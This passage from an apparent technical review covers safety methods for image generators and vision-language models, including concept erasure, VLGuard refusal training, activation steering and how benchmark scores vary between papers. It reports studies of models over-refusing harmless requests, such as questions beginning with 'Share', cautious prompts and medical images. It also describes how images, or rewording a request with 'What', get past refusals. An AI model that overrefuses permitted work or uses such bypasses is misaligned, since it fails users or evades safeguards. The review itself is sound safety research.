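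Calculating both gradients at every step would double the computation needed for training. Z-Erase instead tracks the preservation loss from step to step, raising $\lambda$ when the loss has grown too fast and lowering it otherwise. Jiang and colleagues prove that the total increase in this loss is at most on the order of the number of steps times $\varepsilon$ times the learning rate. With their settings (1,000 steps and 0.001 for each of the others), that product is 0.001. They compute the preservation loss on an empty prompt and a chosen set of concepts, so the guarantee doesn't cover other prompts or concepts.

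The table gives the number of nudity detections on the I2P prompts, with FID and CLIP score on everyday captions.

| Method on Z-Image Turbo | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 649 | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| ESD | 362 | 32.0 | 27.1 |
| MACE | 199 | 28.8 | 30.5 |
| UCE | 157 | 38.4 | 21.7 |
| Z-Erase without preservation | 148 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| Z-Erase | 161 | 26.5 | 31.3 |

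Z-Erase removed about as much nudity as UCE, leaving a quarter of the detections, and did far less harm to ordinary pictures. Preserving those pictures added only 13 detections, which is a good tradeoff. Z-Erase barely changed FID and CLIP score, but neither did DES change them much, so these results don't rule out a loss of detail. Thirty people who compared the pictures also rated Z-Erase best overall.

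### OPSD-Erase and the danger of a broken generator

In a November 2026 paper, Zheng and colleagues start from a mismatch between training and use. A generator builds a picture step by step, with each step starting from the result of the last. Many erasure methods train on half-finished pictures from the original model, but the edited model soon produces different ones, which it was not trained on.

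OPSD-Erase lets the model being edited generate pictures from noise and trains it on the half-finished pictures it actually reaches. Let $f_\theta(x_t,c)$ be the result of one sampling step by the edited model and $f_0(x_t,c)$ the result of the same step by a frozen copy of the original. For an unsafe prompt $c_1$ and a safe replacement $c_2$, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\lVert f_\theta(x_t,c_1)-f_0(x_t,c_2)\rVert^2$$

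summed over all the steps. The edited model learns to respond to the unsafe prompt as the original would to the safe one. For harmless prompts, the loss compares the two models on the same prompt, which preserves their behaviour.

On Z-Image, the team compared this method with a version of ESD they had adapted to the new architecture. They erased sexual content alone, checking the outputs with NudeNet, and then all seven I2P categories at once, checking the outputs with Q16. The flagged columns are percentages.

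| Model | Flagged, sexual content erased | GenEval | Flagged, seven categories erased | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.6 | 61.2 | 12.2 | 61.2 |
| Adapted ESD | 1.8 | 54.1 | 1.3 | 14.5 |
| OPSD-Erase | 1.1 | 59.1 | 4.1 | 55.2 |

When erasing seven categories, the adapted ESD had the best safety score but was practically useless as an image generator. Its GenEval score of 14.5 means that it usually failed to draw even simple objects correctly, and a detector finds little to flag in such pictures. Erasing sexual content alone lowered its GenEval score by a more typical 7.2 points, so the collapse came from trying to remove many categories at once.

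The collapse also happens when the erased concepts are harmless. Zheng and colleagues erased ten everyday things together, including bananas, cats and umbrellas, and the adapted ESD fell to 15.2 on GenEval. The erasure was also incomplete, since umbrellas still appeared in half of the pictures that should have had none. OPSD-Erase removed all ten and scored 60.1. When the team erased the concepts one after another instead, the final score was 61.6.

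OPSD-Erase did little damage to the model's pictures, even though it fine-tunes the shared weights of a single-stream model through low-rank updates to the attention layers. This complicates the explanation from Jiang and colleagues, who say that fine-tuning those weights inevitably damages the pictures. The two groups used different versions of Z-Image, but the training loss and examples evidently matter as well as the architecture.

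OPSD-Erase takes more computing time because it generates pictures throughout training, and its results depend on the choice of safe replacement. In the everyday test, replacing cats with dogs and wine with milk was harmless, but a badly chosen replacement for sexual content could teach the generator to depict the people involved in a biased way. There is also no guarantee that the erasure is complete, and people can sometimes recover erased content from an edited model.

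Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, likewise train a generator on its own output, but with reinforcement learning. The generator draws several pictures for each prompt, and a CLIP-style model scores how well each one fits. For an unsafe prompt, the score uses a text embedding shifted towards safety:

$$r=z_{\text{image}}\cdot\frac{z_{\text{text}}+\alpha v}{\lVert z_{\text{text}}+\alpha v\rVert}$$

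The direction $v$ points from the average embedding of unsafe descriptions to the average embedding of safe ones. Training then favours pictures that score above the average for pictures generated from the same prompt. Nudity detections fell from 646 to 15, and the GenEval score rose from 42.1 to 47.8.

The harmless training prompts were written in the style of GenEval, so the generator's gain may come from practice on the kind of example in the test, as with Safe-CLIP's better retrieval on COCO. Testing on TIFA, or on long prompts like those in the SAGE tests, would show whether the erasure method also improves the generator on other kinds of prompts, which would be remarkable.

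## Models that answer questions about images

Unlike an image encoder, a model such as LLaVA can refuse a request. Developers can therefore leave the encoder unchanged and train the language model to decline unsafe requests, instead of switching to a safer encoder such as Safe-CLIP. The main risk is then over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests or sanitises its answers to them.

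### How the parts fit together

In most of these models, a small network called a projector, $P$, connects the image encoder $V$ to the language model. It converts the encoder's vectors for an image $I$ into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Reminder*, give the formula, here in slightly different notation:

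$$x_{\text{img}}=P(V(I)),\qquad \pi(y\mid x_{\text{img}},x_{\text{txt}})=\prod_{t=1}^{N}\pi(y_t\mid x_{\text{img}},x_{\text{txt}},y_{<t})$$

The probability of an answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each token's probability depends on the image, the question $x_{\text{txt}}$ and the tokens before it, so a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" usually continues as a refusal.

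LLaVA-1.5 combines CLIP's image encoder with Vicuna, a language model that already refuses many harmful requests. Its developers keep the encoder fixed and train the projector and Vicuna on questions about images. This changes the weights that produce refusals, so the model can stop refusing some harmful requests. Later safety training changes the same weights and can make the model worse at using the image or make it refuse harmless requests.

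### Visual training weakens refusals

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, gave language models the same text-only questions before and after visual training. The questions came from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that look similar, such as how to shoot a photo. The figures are the percentage of questions answered.

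| Model | AdvBench | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.3 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, built on Vicuna | 6.5 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, flagged training data removed | 5.8 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2, built on Llama 2 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

Both models answered more questions of every kind after visual training, so they seem to have become more compliant in general. This was partly an improvement, because Vicuna had refused a quarter of the harmless questions before it.

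Harmful training data explains some of the loss of refusals. A classifier flagged 247 samples in LLaVA's data, including explicit sexual material, but retraining without them only partly restored the refusals. The samples had a larger effect with LoRA, where LLaVA answered 31.0% of the unsafe XSTest questions when trained with the flagged samples and 21.5% when trained without them.

Adding an image to the request can have a much larger effect. Liu, Shang and colleagues, in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested LLaVA-7B on VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 harmful written requests with ordinary photographs that aren't needed for the answer. The share of unsafe replies was 1.91% for the requests alone, 61.53% with the photographs and 56.87% with a blank image. The weights were the same in every case, so forgetting can't explain the difference. LLaVA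 could still refuse harmful requests, but adding an image prevented most of its refusals.

Newer models don't all react this way. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusals of harmful requests from 90.7% to 76.9%. Any image, even a blank one, raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 85.6% to between 88% and 99%.

### VLGuard

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard to restore refusals and extend them to images. Its training set has 2,000 images, about half of them harmful, from collections of Flickr photographs, memes, advertisements and pictures of objects such as weapons and cigarettes. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to label each image as harmful or safe and to generate the questions and answers. Each safe image has one harmless question for the model to answer and one harmful question for it to refuse.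 Each harmful image has one question and a refusal that explains the problem. The data therefore contain no example of a legitimate question about a harmful image.

Only 199 of the training images are in the "sexually explicit" category. None of the source collections specialises in pornography, so these images are probably milder than NudeNet's.

Developers can use the data in two ways. Post-hoc fine-tuning trains a finished model further on VLGuard and 5,000 examples from its original training data. This took less than an hour on two A100 processors for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Mixed fine-tuning repeats the visual training with VLGuard added to the full training set, where it makes up about 0.3% of LLaVA's data. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B as percentages. The last column averages accuracy on ScienceQA (school science questions) and VizWiz (questions that blind people asked about their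 own photographs).

| Training | Harmful questions about safe images answered | Questions about harmful images answered | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Visual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5 | 72.6 | 91.2 | 61.4 |
| VLGuard alone | 0.5 | 0.0 | 41.6 | 61.6 |
| Post-hoc | 0.9 | 0.2 | 80.8 | 62.8 |
| Mixed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 82.4 | 62.6 |

After training on VLGuard alone, the model refused most harmless XSTest questions, but its visual accuracy stayed the same, so testing only accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Mixing ordinary data into the training corrected most of the excess refusals, and 5,000 text-only examples worked about as well as LLaVA's own data.

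Zong and colleagues don't report results for sexual images separately. The test set has 442 harmful images, 111 of them sexually explicit. The mixed model answered questions about 0.9% of the harmful images, which is four images, so it answered questions about at most four of the sexually explicit ones.

The visual examples were necessary. When LLaVA was trained on text-only safety data instead, it still answered questions about 56.6% of the harmful images. A model trained on 500 images, none of them about privacy, refused to answer questions about any of the harmful privacy images in the test set. This may be real generalisation, or the model may have learned to refuse based on cues that have little to do with harm.

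### What "almost no cost" left out

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found strong evidence of such cues. In VLGuard, more than 80% of the safe questions begin with "What", while "Share" appears only in unsafe ones. The team reworded questions to begin with either word and retested LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also used safe questions from SPA-VL, another safety dataset. All figures are percentages.

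| Model | Unsafe VLGuard questions answered | Reworded with "What" | Safe VLGuard questions refused | Reworded with "Share" | Safe SPA-VL questions refused | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.7 | 78.5 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 68.7 | 78.2 |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.2 | 46.8 | 2.7 | 90.8 | 60.4 | 78.0 |
| RMU unlearning | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 18.1 | 77.0 |

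The "almost no cost" claim holds on VQAv2, a large set of ordinary questions about photographs, where accuracy fell by at most half a point. But the VLGuard models refused more than 90% of harmless questions that began with "Share", and most of the safe SPA-VL questions even without rewording. The refusal rate on the SPA-VL questions rose by more than 45 points from the original model's 14.7%. Some of these questions may be borderline, since the dataset is about safety and the original model also refused some of them, but that doesn't explain such a large rise.

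The problem did not show up on VLGuard's own test set because the safe questions there look like the safe training questions. Safe-CLIP's forgetting similarly did not show up in retrieval on COCO.

The "What" figures somewhat overstate the weakness, because the team tried three rewordings of each unsafe question and counted a success if any of them worked. With one rewording, the mixed model still gave unsafe answers to 24.7% of the questions, which is a serious failure because the rewording doesn't change the request.

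The last row of the table comes from a method that trains without refusals. For an unsafe input $x$, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) moves the activations $M_\theta(x)$ in one of the model's layers towards a random vector $v$, scaled by a constant $c$:

$$\lVert M_\theta(x)-c\,v\rVert^2$$

A second loss on ordinary questions protects the model's other abilities. RMU avoids most of the over-refusal because it doesn't train the model on example refusals, but the model then usually gives irrelevant replies to unsafe questions instead of refusing. On VLGuard's unsafe questions, 94.0% of replies were irrelevant and 4.8% were refusals. A user who gets an irrelevant reply may not realise that a safety measure caused it.

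### Shifting activations at run time

Liu and colleagues try to recover Vicuna's refusals without training. Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM, ACL 2025), corrects the model's activations while it processes a request. It builds on the finding that a blank image is enough to suppress refusals, and treats this effect as a shift in the activations that can be measured and reversed.

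For each layer, let $h_o$ be the activation at the last token of the request when the model receives the real image. Let $h_t$ be the activation for the text alone, and $h_c$ the activation for the text with a meaningless image. The difference $h_c-h_t$ then captures the effect of having an image at all, apart from its content. If $h^*$ is the activation without this shift, the assumption is

$$h_o=h^*+\alpha\,(h_c-h_t)$$

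and the corrected activation is therefore

$$h^*=h_o+\alpha\,(h_t-h_c)$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one that leads to refusal when it is high and one that represents what the photograph shows. Let the text alone give (5, 0), the text with a blank image (1, 0), and the text with the photograph (1.5, 3). With $\alpha=1$, the correction adds (4, 0) and gives (5.5, 3), which restores the refusal and keeps the content of the photograph. (The paper's last formula subtracts the correction instead of adding it. That would push the activation further from the text-only one, so it is presumably a misprint.)

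The sample-level version computes the shift for every request, which takes extra passes through the model. The dataset-level version uses one direction per layer, found by principal component analysis of the shifts in a set of examples. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies on VLSafe and on JailbreakLLMs, a set of prompts written to get past safety measures. In LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 scores replies about everyday photographs by comparing them with reference answers.

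| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLSafe | JailbreakLLMs | LLaVA-Bench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.53 | 21.52 | 79.20 | 68.03 |
| CMRM, dataset-level | 5.41 | 8.33 | 78.70 | 65.89 |
| CMRM, sample-level | 3.15 | 4.55 | 77.30 | 66.14 |
| VLGuard, mixed | 2.03 | 0.76 | 87.80 | 69.28 |

CMRM brought the rate of unsafe replies on VLSafe close to the text-only rate of 1.91%, and the sample-level version lowered the score on each usefulness test by about two points. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA lost less than half a point on either test, while its rate of unsafe replies on VLSafe fell from 31.80% to 0.79%. VLGuard did better on all four measures for the smaller model, so CMRM's advantage is that it needs no training. Liu and colleagues found that setting CMRM's strength, $\alpha$, well above 1 makes a model too conservative to be useful.

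These results concern harmful text, since VLSafe's photographs are harmless. CMRM makes the model respond more as it would to the words alone. If someone uploads a pornographic image and types "Describe this", those words give no reason to refuse, so CMRM has no refusal to recover. The utility tests also don't measure how often the model refuses harmless questions.

### Does caution displace visual evidence?

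When a model refuses to answer, safety measures may have damaged its use of the image, or it may have the answer but not output it. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *When Safety Overrides Vision*. They varied the instructions but not the training, so their results show the effect of a cautious prompt on models that already had safety training.

Three models were tested on 2,000 ordinary image-question pairs from each of three datasets, once with a standard instruction and once with an instruction to be "safe and cautious" and abstain unless the evidence is clearly visible. Under the standard instruction, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.6 never abstained, and Phi-3-Vision abstained on 4% to 7% of questions, depending on the dataset. Under the cautious one, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 32% of questions from VQAv2, 28% from GQA and 56% from POPE. LLaVA-1.6 abstained on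 3% to 13%, and Phi-3-Vision on 36% to 44%.

To measure the influence of the image, the researchers took the first token of each reply and compared its score (logit) at layer $l$ for the clear image with its score for a heavily blurred copy:

$$V_l=z_l^{\text{clean}}-z_l^{\text{blurred}}$$

If a token scores 8 with the clear image and 5 with the blurred one, $V_l$ is 3. A value near zero would mean the image's details made no difference. When the models abstained, $V_l$ stayed far from zero throughout the network, although it weakened in the later layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA. Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the visual evidence is still present in these cases.

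The measure does not fully support that conclusion. When a model abstains, its first token belongs to the refusal, such as "Not" in "Not visible". $V_l$ then shows only that the image affects the refusal, not that the model has the correct answer.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers computed the average difference between activations for abstentions and for answers, and subtracted it while the model was running. These are the results for Qwen3-VL under the cautious instruction, in per cent.

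| Dataset | Correct, before and after | Abstained, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |

On VQAv2, most of the recovered answers were correct, so the model had information it could have used to answer earlier. On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong answers by 30, which is about what guessing would achieve on its yes-or-no questions. This suggests that some questions were better left unanswered, or that the intervention itself disrupted the model.

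A model can recognise a hazard in an image and still judge the image safe. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of an image and a request that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In one image, a detergent pod lies on a child's saucer. The models judged 78 of these unsafe images safe, but in 61 of those cases they correctly answered a question about the dangerous detail. Recognising something and acting on it are partly separate in these models, so a developer can change what a model refuses without changing what it recognises.

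### Refusals of nudity and medical images

Little of this evidence is about sexual content. Sexual images make up a tenth of VLGuard's training set, VLSafe's images are harmless, and the last two studies use everyday scenes and general hazards. The clearest results on sexual images still come from the tests of safer encoders in LLaVA.

Adding an image can itself cause models to refuse harmless requests. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The figures are the percentage of requests refused.

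| Model | Text only | With a blank image | With filler text instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0 | 74.1 | 43.5 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8 | 23.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5 | 15.6 | 29.6 |

All three also refused more harmful requests when the blank image was present, so the image made them stricter overall. For Gemma, filler text had an even larger effect, which suggests that it reacts to longer inputs rather than to images themselves.

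Nudity triggers refusals even in legitimate research. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) used standard picture sets from psychology to test whether models can predict viewers' emotions. GPT-4.1 blocked only images of erotic scenes, nudity or exposed intimate parts. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked those and gore, including images of predators eating prey.

Refusal rates for medical images vary widely. In *An Exploratory Study*, researchers showed 16 urological images to four chatbots in May 2025. Gemini declined all 16 and Copilot declined four, while ChatGPT and Grok answered every time. The sample is tiny and the chatbots have since changed. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports a much larger test on dental X-rays, with 8,460 requests per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never refused. About 2.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 replied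 that it was unable to determine an answer, perhaps because some images were ambiguous. A medical subject therefore doesn't always cause refusals. But dental X-rays show no skin, so this test doesn't show how models respond to medical photographs that contain nudity.

### A photograph of a breast lesion

A clinician might upload a photograph of a breast with an ulcerated lesion beside the nipple and ask for a description of the lesion's border and surface. The request is legitimate, but the image contains nudity and an open wound, both of which safety systems are designed to detect.

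A separate filter may block the photograph before the model processes it. *SafeVision* (2025), an image filter, puts all images of a naked female breast in one category and body lesions in another, "grotesque", so this photograph fits both. A policy in *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) also flags exposed nipples and severe skin conditions, but it exempts medical illustrations, pathological diagrams and health education material. That exemption, if read strictly, might not cover a clinician's own photograph of a patient.

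If the photograph reaches a model trained on VLGuard, the model may still refuse. The instructions given to GPT-4V for writing the dataset listed tailored medical advice as harmful, and 100 of the training images are in the "professional advice" category. The wording of the request could also decide whether the model answers, with "What does the border look like?" more likely to get an answer than "Share your assessment of the border."

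A neutral description of a breast lesion would report its position, irregular border and broken skin, without sexual language or a diagnosis. The model can do this only if its encoder still represents the breast and the lesion accurately. The same model would also describe a stolen nude photograph for anyone who uploaded it, though that person already has the picture and would learn little from a clinical description. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tests models with the fixed request "Describe the image", but its images contain written instructions. A similar test with clinical photographs would be more useful here.

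Changing the encoder could make a model describe an image wrongly, which may be worse than refusing to answer. Safe-CLIP was trained to move nudity and blood towards harmless scenes, so LLaVA might describe a lesion as healthy skin or a nude woman as clothed. Nobody has tested this on lesions, but the same encoder turned a sink of red liquid into a sink of water.

| Approach | Likely reply to the clinician | How the clinician could notice a failure |
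|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No description | The refusal is obvious |
| Neutral description | The lesion's border, surface and position | By comparing the reply with the photograph |
| Changed encoder | Possibly healthy or covered skin | By comparing the reply with the photograph |

A clinician would notice if the reply described a clothed woman, but might miss a smaller error, such as an irregular border described as smooth. In an automated system that sorts photographs before a doctor sees them, nobody would check the reply against the photograph, and a reply that wrongly described the skin as healthy could delay treatment. For medical use, the best choice is an unaltered encoder and a model that describes images neutrally, with access limited to clinicians. A general consumer app could reasonably refuse, as long as it tells the user plainly that it is refusing. An altered encoder is suitable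 only where a false description would do no harm.

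## Why the same model scores differently in different papers

Different papers report very different scores for the same model, which makes it hard to choose between these methods using published scores. On I2P's sexual prompts, classifiers flagged 15.9% of Safe-CLIP's images in one paper, 13.6% in another and 1.6% in a third. The table lists the main disagreements. All figures are percentages, except in the last row, which gives the fall in average accuracy in percentage points.

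| Test | Model | Safe-CLIP paper | HySAC paper | UWM paper | SafeR-CLIP paper | ShieldCLIP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P sexual prompts: flagged images | Original | 24.8 | – | – | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| | Safe-CLIP | 15.9 | – | – | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| Unsafe captions, NudeNet images: unsafe top result | Original | 57.1 | 21.8 | – | 99.6 | 57.1 |
| | Safe-CLIP | 8.4 | 7.4 | – | 43.1 | 8.2 |
| LLaVA on NudeNet images: unsafe descriptions | Original | 62.6 | – | – | 75.5 | 58.6 |
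| | Safe-CLIP | 26.7 | – | – | 31.5 | 14.6 |
| ViSU: unsafe caption finds its safe photograph | Safe-CLIP | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 14.5 | – |
| Zero-shot accuracy: points lost | Safe-CLIP | – | −0.1 | 18.5 | 22.1 | 6.8 |

The ViSU row is the most reassuring because it shows that the result is reproducible when the encoder and test stay the same. D'Incà and colleagues, a separate group, got 7.9%, while the Safe-CLIP paper reports 8.0%. The 14.5% comes from a different encoder. Yousaf and colleagues retrained Safe-CLIP with the same settings as the other methods they tested, which is a fair way to compare training losses, but their scores are not for the version of Safe-CLIP that people can download.

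### One set of prompts, two ways of scoring

For I2P, Poppi and colleagues generated five images per prompt and combined the verdicts of NudeNet and Q16. The ShieldCLIP paper does the same. Yousaf and colleagues generated three images per prompt. They used NudeNet alone for the sexual prompts and Q16 for the other six categories. Generating fewer images makes the result noisier but should not shift it up or down.

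The next table separates sexual prompts from the other six categories, whose scores are averaged here with equal weight. SLD is Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that needs no training, at its strong setting. All figures are the percentage of images flagged.

| Model | Sexual: Safe-CLIP paper | Sexual: SafeR-CLIP paper | Sexual: ShieldCLIP paper | Others: Safe-CLIP paper | Others: SafeR-CLIP paper | Others: ShieldCLIP paper |
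|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.8 | 24.6 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| SLD | 7.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 15.4 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Safe-CLIP | 15.9 | 1.6 | 13.6 | 25.4 | 18.6 | 23.2 |
| SafeR-CLIP | – | 1.4 | 10.4 | – | 18.4 | 18.5 |

SafeR-CLIP shows the detector's effect most clearly. Its scores on the other six categories are almost identical in the two papers (18.4% and 18.5%), which suggests that both groups tested the same weights. On sexual prompts, its score rises from 1.4% with NudeNet alone to 10.4% with NudeNet and Q16 together. NudeNet detects only nudity, while Q16 also flags blood, weapons and other disturbing content, so most of the extra nine points are presumably images without visible nudity.

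Retraining explains a smaller part of the gap. In Yousaf and colleagues' test, the retrained Safe-CLIP scored nearly the same as SafeR-CLIP, so with both detectors it would probably also have scored about 10%. The ordinary Safe-CLIP scored 13.6%, so roughly nine of the 12 points between 1.6% and 13.6% seem to come from scoring and three from retraining.

This split is approximate because the original generator's scores don't fit it well. If an image counts as unsafe when either detector flags it, adding Q16 can only raise the score. But the original generator scored 24.6% with NudeNet alone and 24.1% to 24.8% with both. Q16 is unlikely to have added nine points to SafeR-CLIP's score and almost nothing to the original's. The groups probably also used different NudeNet settings, such as the confidence threshold or the body parts counted. Two papers with matching baseline scores may therefore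 have scored their images differently.

The remaining difference, between 15.9% and 13.6%, arose even though both papers used the same two detectors and the same number of images. SLD's score also fell by 2.4 points between those papers, while the score for ESD, the older erasure method, rose from 17.7% to 21.5%. Scores can evidently differ by up to about four points between papers without any deliberate change in the test.

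The papers also calculate their averages over all of I2P differently. The Safe-CLIP paper reports 35.7% for the original generator, but the plain mean of its seven category scores is 38.9%, so its average presumably gives more weight to categories with more prompts. The other two papers report plain means of 37.1% and 38.1%. The original generator's score therefore seems to rise from the first paper to the later ones, but it falls slightly if plain means are used for all three.

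The same model can score differently even within one paper. Safe-CLIP's main results report that NudeNet and Q16 flagged 26.2% of the images Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated from ViSU's unsafe test captions, while its supplement reports 43.8%.

### Which captions search which pool

In the retrieval test on real images, the papers differ in which of ViSU's unsafe captions they use as queries.

| Paper | Captions used as queries | Original CLIP, NudeNet images | Original CLIP, SMID images |
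|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | Sexual ones for NudeNet, all others for SMID | 57.1 | 47.8 |
| HySAC | All 5,000 for both | 21.8 | 44.8 |
| SafeR-CLIP | ViSU test captions | 99.6 | 97.0 |

The choice of captions explains the HySAC figure well. Only two of ViSU's twenty categories are sexual, so about nine in ten of the 5,000 captions describe things like theft or violence, which a nude photograph matches poorly. If the sexual captions still returned unsafe images 57.1% of the time, the others would have to return them about 18% of the time to give an overall rate of 21.8%. The SMID result supports this explanation, because the Safe-CLIP paper already used 18 of the 20 categories there, and switching to all 20 changed the score by only three points.

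The 99.6% is harder to explain, because Yousaf and colleagues describe nearly the same test as the Safe-CLIP paper. One candidate is the size of the pool. Suppose there are $m$ unsafe and $n$ safe images, and each unsafe image is $w$ times as likely as a safe one to rank first. The chance of an unsafe top result is then

$$P=\frac{wm}{wm+n}$$

With $m=1{,}000$ and $n=10{,}000$, as in the Safe-CLIP paper, an encoder that ranked images at random would return an unsafe one 9.1% of the time. A score of 57.1% corresponds to $w\approx13.3$. Doubling the number of unsafe images would raise the score to about 73% without any change to the encoder, so a paper needs to state both $m$ and $n$. But with the same $w$ and 1,000 unsafe images, a score of 99.6% would require a pool with only about 53 safe images, so the contents of the pool must have differed too. For example, if the pool also held the images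 generated from the query captions, CLIP would rank one of those first in most searches.

Safe-CLIP's rate of unsafe results rose from 8.4% to 43.1% for captions but fell from 28.8% to 13.0% for image queries. A harder pool alone can't explain both changes, and retraining may have contributed.

The ShieldCLIP paper mixes several of these protocols in one table. Poppi and colleagues say they searched the real images with captions from ViSUv2. But their six scores for the original CLIP on real images match the 2024 scores to the decimal, which would be very unlikely with different captions. HySAC's six scores also match those in its own paper, where the queries were all 5,000 ViSU captions. These rows were almost certainly copied. ShieldCLIP's rates of under 0.5% may be excellent, but without a score for the original CLIP on the new captions, readers can't tell how difficult the test was.

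SafeR-CLIP's results almost reverse between its own paper and the ShieldCLIP paper. When NudeNet images were searched, 27.0% of its results were unsafe in its own paper and 0.0% in the ShieldCLIP paper. When NudeNet images were the queries, the rates were 10.7% and 70.3%. Caption style might contribute to the 70.3% rate. SafeR-CLIP moves unsafe images towards COCO's tidy sentences, but in the pool being searched, the harmless captions are fragments of web text and only the unsafe captions are tidy sentences. However, ShieldCLIP also trains on tidy sentences and scored 0.0%, so style can't be the whole explanation.

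SafeR-CLIP and Safe-CLIP also rank differently across papers on the LLaVA test. In the SafeR-CLIP paper, 25.4% of LLaVA's descriptions of NudeNet images were unsafe with SafeR-CLIP, compared with 31.5% with the retrained Safe-CLIP. In the ShieldCLIP paper, the rates were 17.4% with SafeR-CLIP and 14.6% with Safe-CLIP. The SafeR-CLIP paper used only LLaMA-3.1-8B to judge the descriptions, while the ShieldCLIP paper counted a description as unsafe if either LLaMA-3.1-8B or GPT-3.5 flagged it.

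### Eleven datasets or six

All the accuracy figures in the first table are zero-shot, including those on ShieldCLIP's six datasets.

The alternative is to train a simple classifier on the embeddings of labelled images. Suppose safety training applies the same rotation $R$ to every image embedding and leaves the text encoder unchanged. Zero-shot classification now compares $RV_0(v)$ with the old text embeddings and may fail completely, but a trained classifier would do as well as before because it can learn weights that undo the rotation. A low zero-shot score therefore doesn't show whether the encoder has lost the features that distinguish two flowers or only the match between those features and the flowers' names. The difference matters for LLaVA, which uses only the image encoder. Running both tests on Flowers102 would help distinguish these losses.

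All the tests are zero-shot, so the difference between Safe-CLIP's drops of 22.1 and 6.8 points must come from the datasets, the encoders or the details of the test. The datasets clearly matter, because excluding Imagenette, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from ShieldCLIP's datasets increases Safe-CLIP's average drop from 6.8 to 11.0 points and ShieldCLIP's from 1.7 to 3.5. None of the three remaining datasets focuses on flowers, cars or aircraft.

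Retraining could also explain some of the gap. On Flowers102, Safe-CLIP lost 34.1 points when Yousaf and colleagues tested a retrained version, and 28.6 points when D'Incà and colleagues tested the model. Both losses are severe, so retraining alone doesn't explain the forgetting.

Test setup can affect a model's score as much as safety training does. On Caltech-101, the original CLIP scored 83.3% in the HySAC paper and 74.8% in the ShieldCLIP paper. Safe-CLIP scored 1.9 points below the original in the HySAC paper and 10.4 points below it in the ShieldCLIP paper. Zero-shot scores depend on how the class names are worded and which images are included, and either could produce this difference. A model's loss relative to the original CLIP in the same test is therefore more informative than an accuracy copied from another paper, but even that loss can vary considerably between papers.

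### What the detectors get wrong

A detector's flagged rate is not the true rate of unsafe images. If a share $u$ of the images is unsafe, and the detector misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the reported rate is

$$q=u(1-m)+(1-u)f$$

For the HySAC paper, Poppi and colleagues measured these errors on nude photographs and on a mixed set of safe and unsafe images.

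| Detector | Nude images missed | Mixed set: unsafe images missed | Mixed set: safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.8% | 24.6% | 4.5% |
| Q16 | 71.5% | 29.4% | 8.3% |

These rates don't fit the accuracies in the same table, so they are only approximate. But the contrast on nude images is large enough to show that Q16 is a poor detector of nudity. Using it alone to detect sexual content would miss most of that content.

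False alarms distort the scores of the safest models most. With a miss rate of 8.8% and a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, a generator whose images are 24% unsafe would score 25.3%, close to the true figure, but one whose images are 1% unsafe would score 5.4%, and more than four-fifths of its flagged images would be harmless. The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of picture. NudeNet and Q16 together flagged only 1.0% of DES's images for sexual prompts, so they can't have wrongly flagged many of those. The mixed set can't be used to measure the rate for harmless pictures of people, because none of its safe photographs contain people.

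The ShieldCLIP paper scores the same generated images with two detectors, which isolates the detector's effect. LlavaGuard is a language model that judges images against a written safety policy. The figures are the percentage of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that each detector flagged.

| Model | NudeNet and Q16 | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
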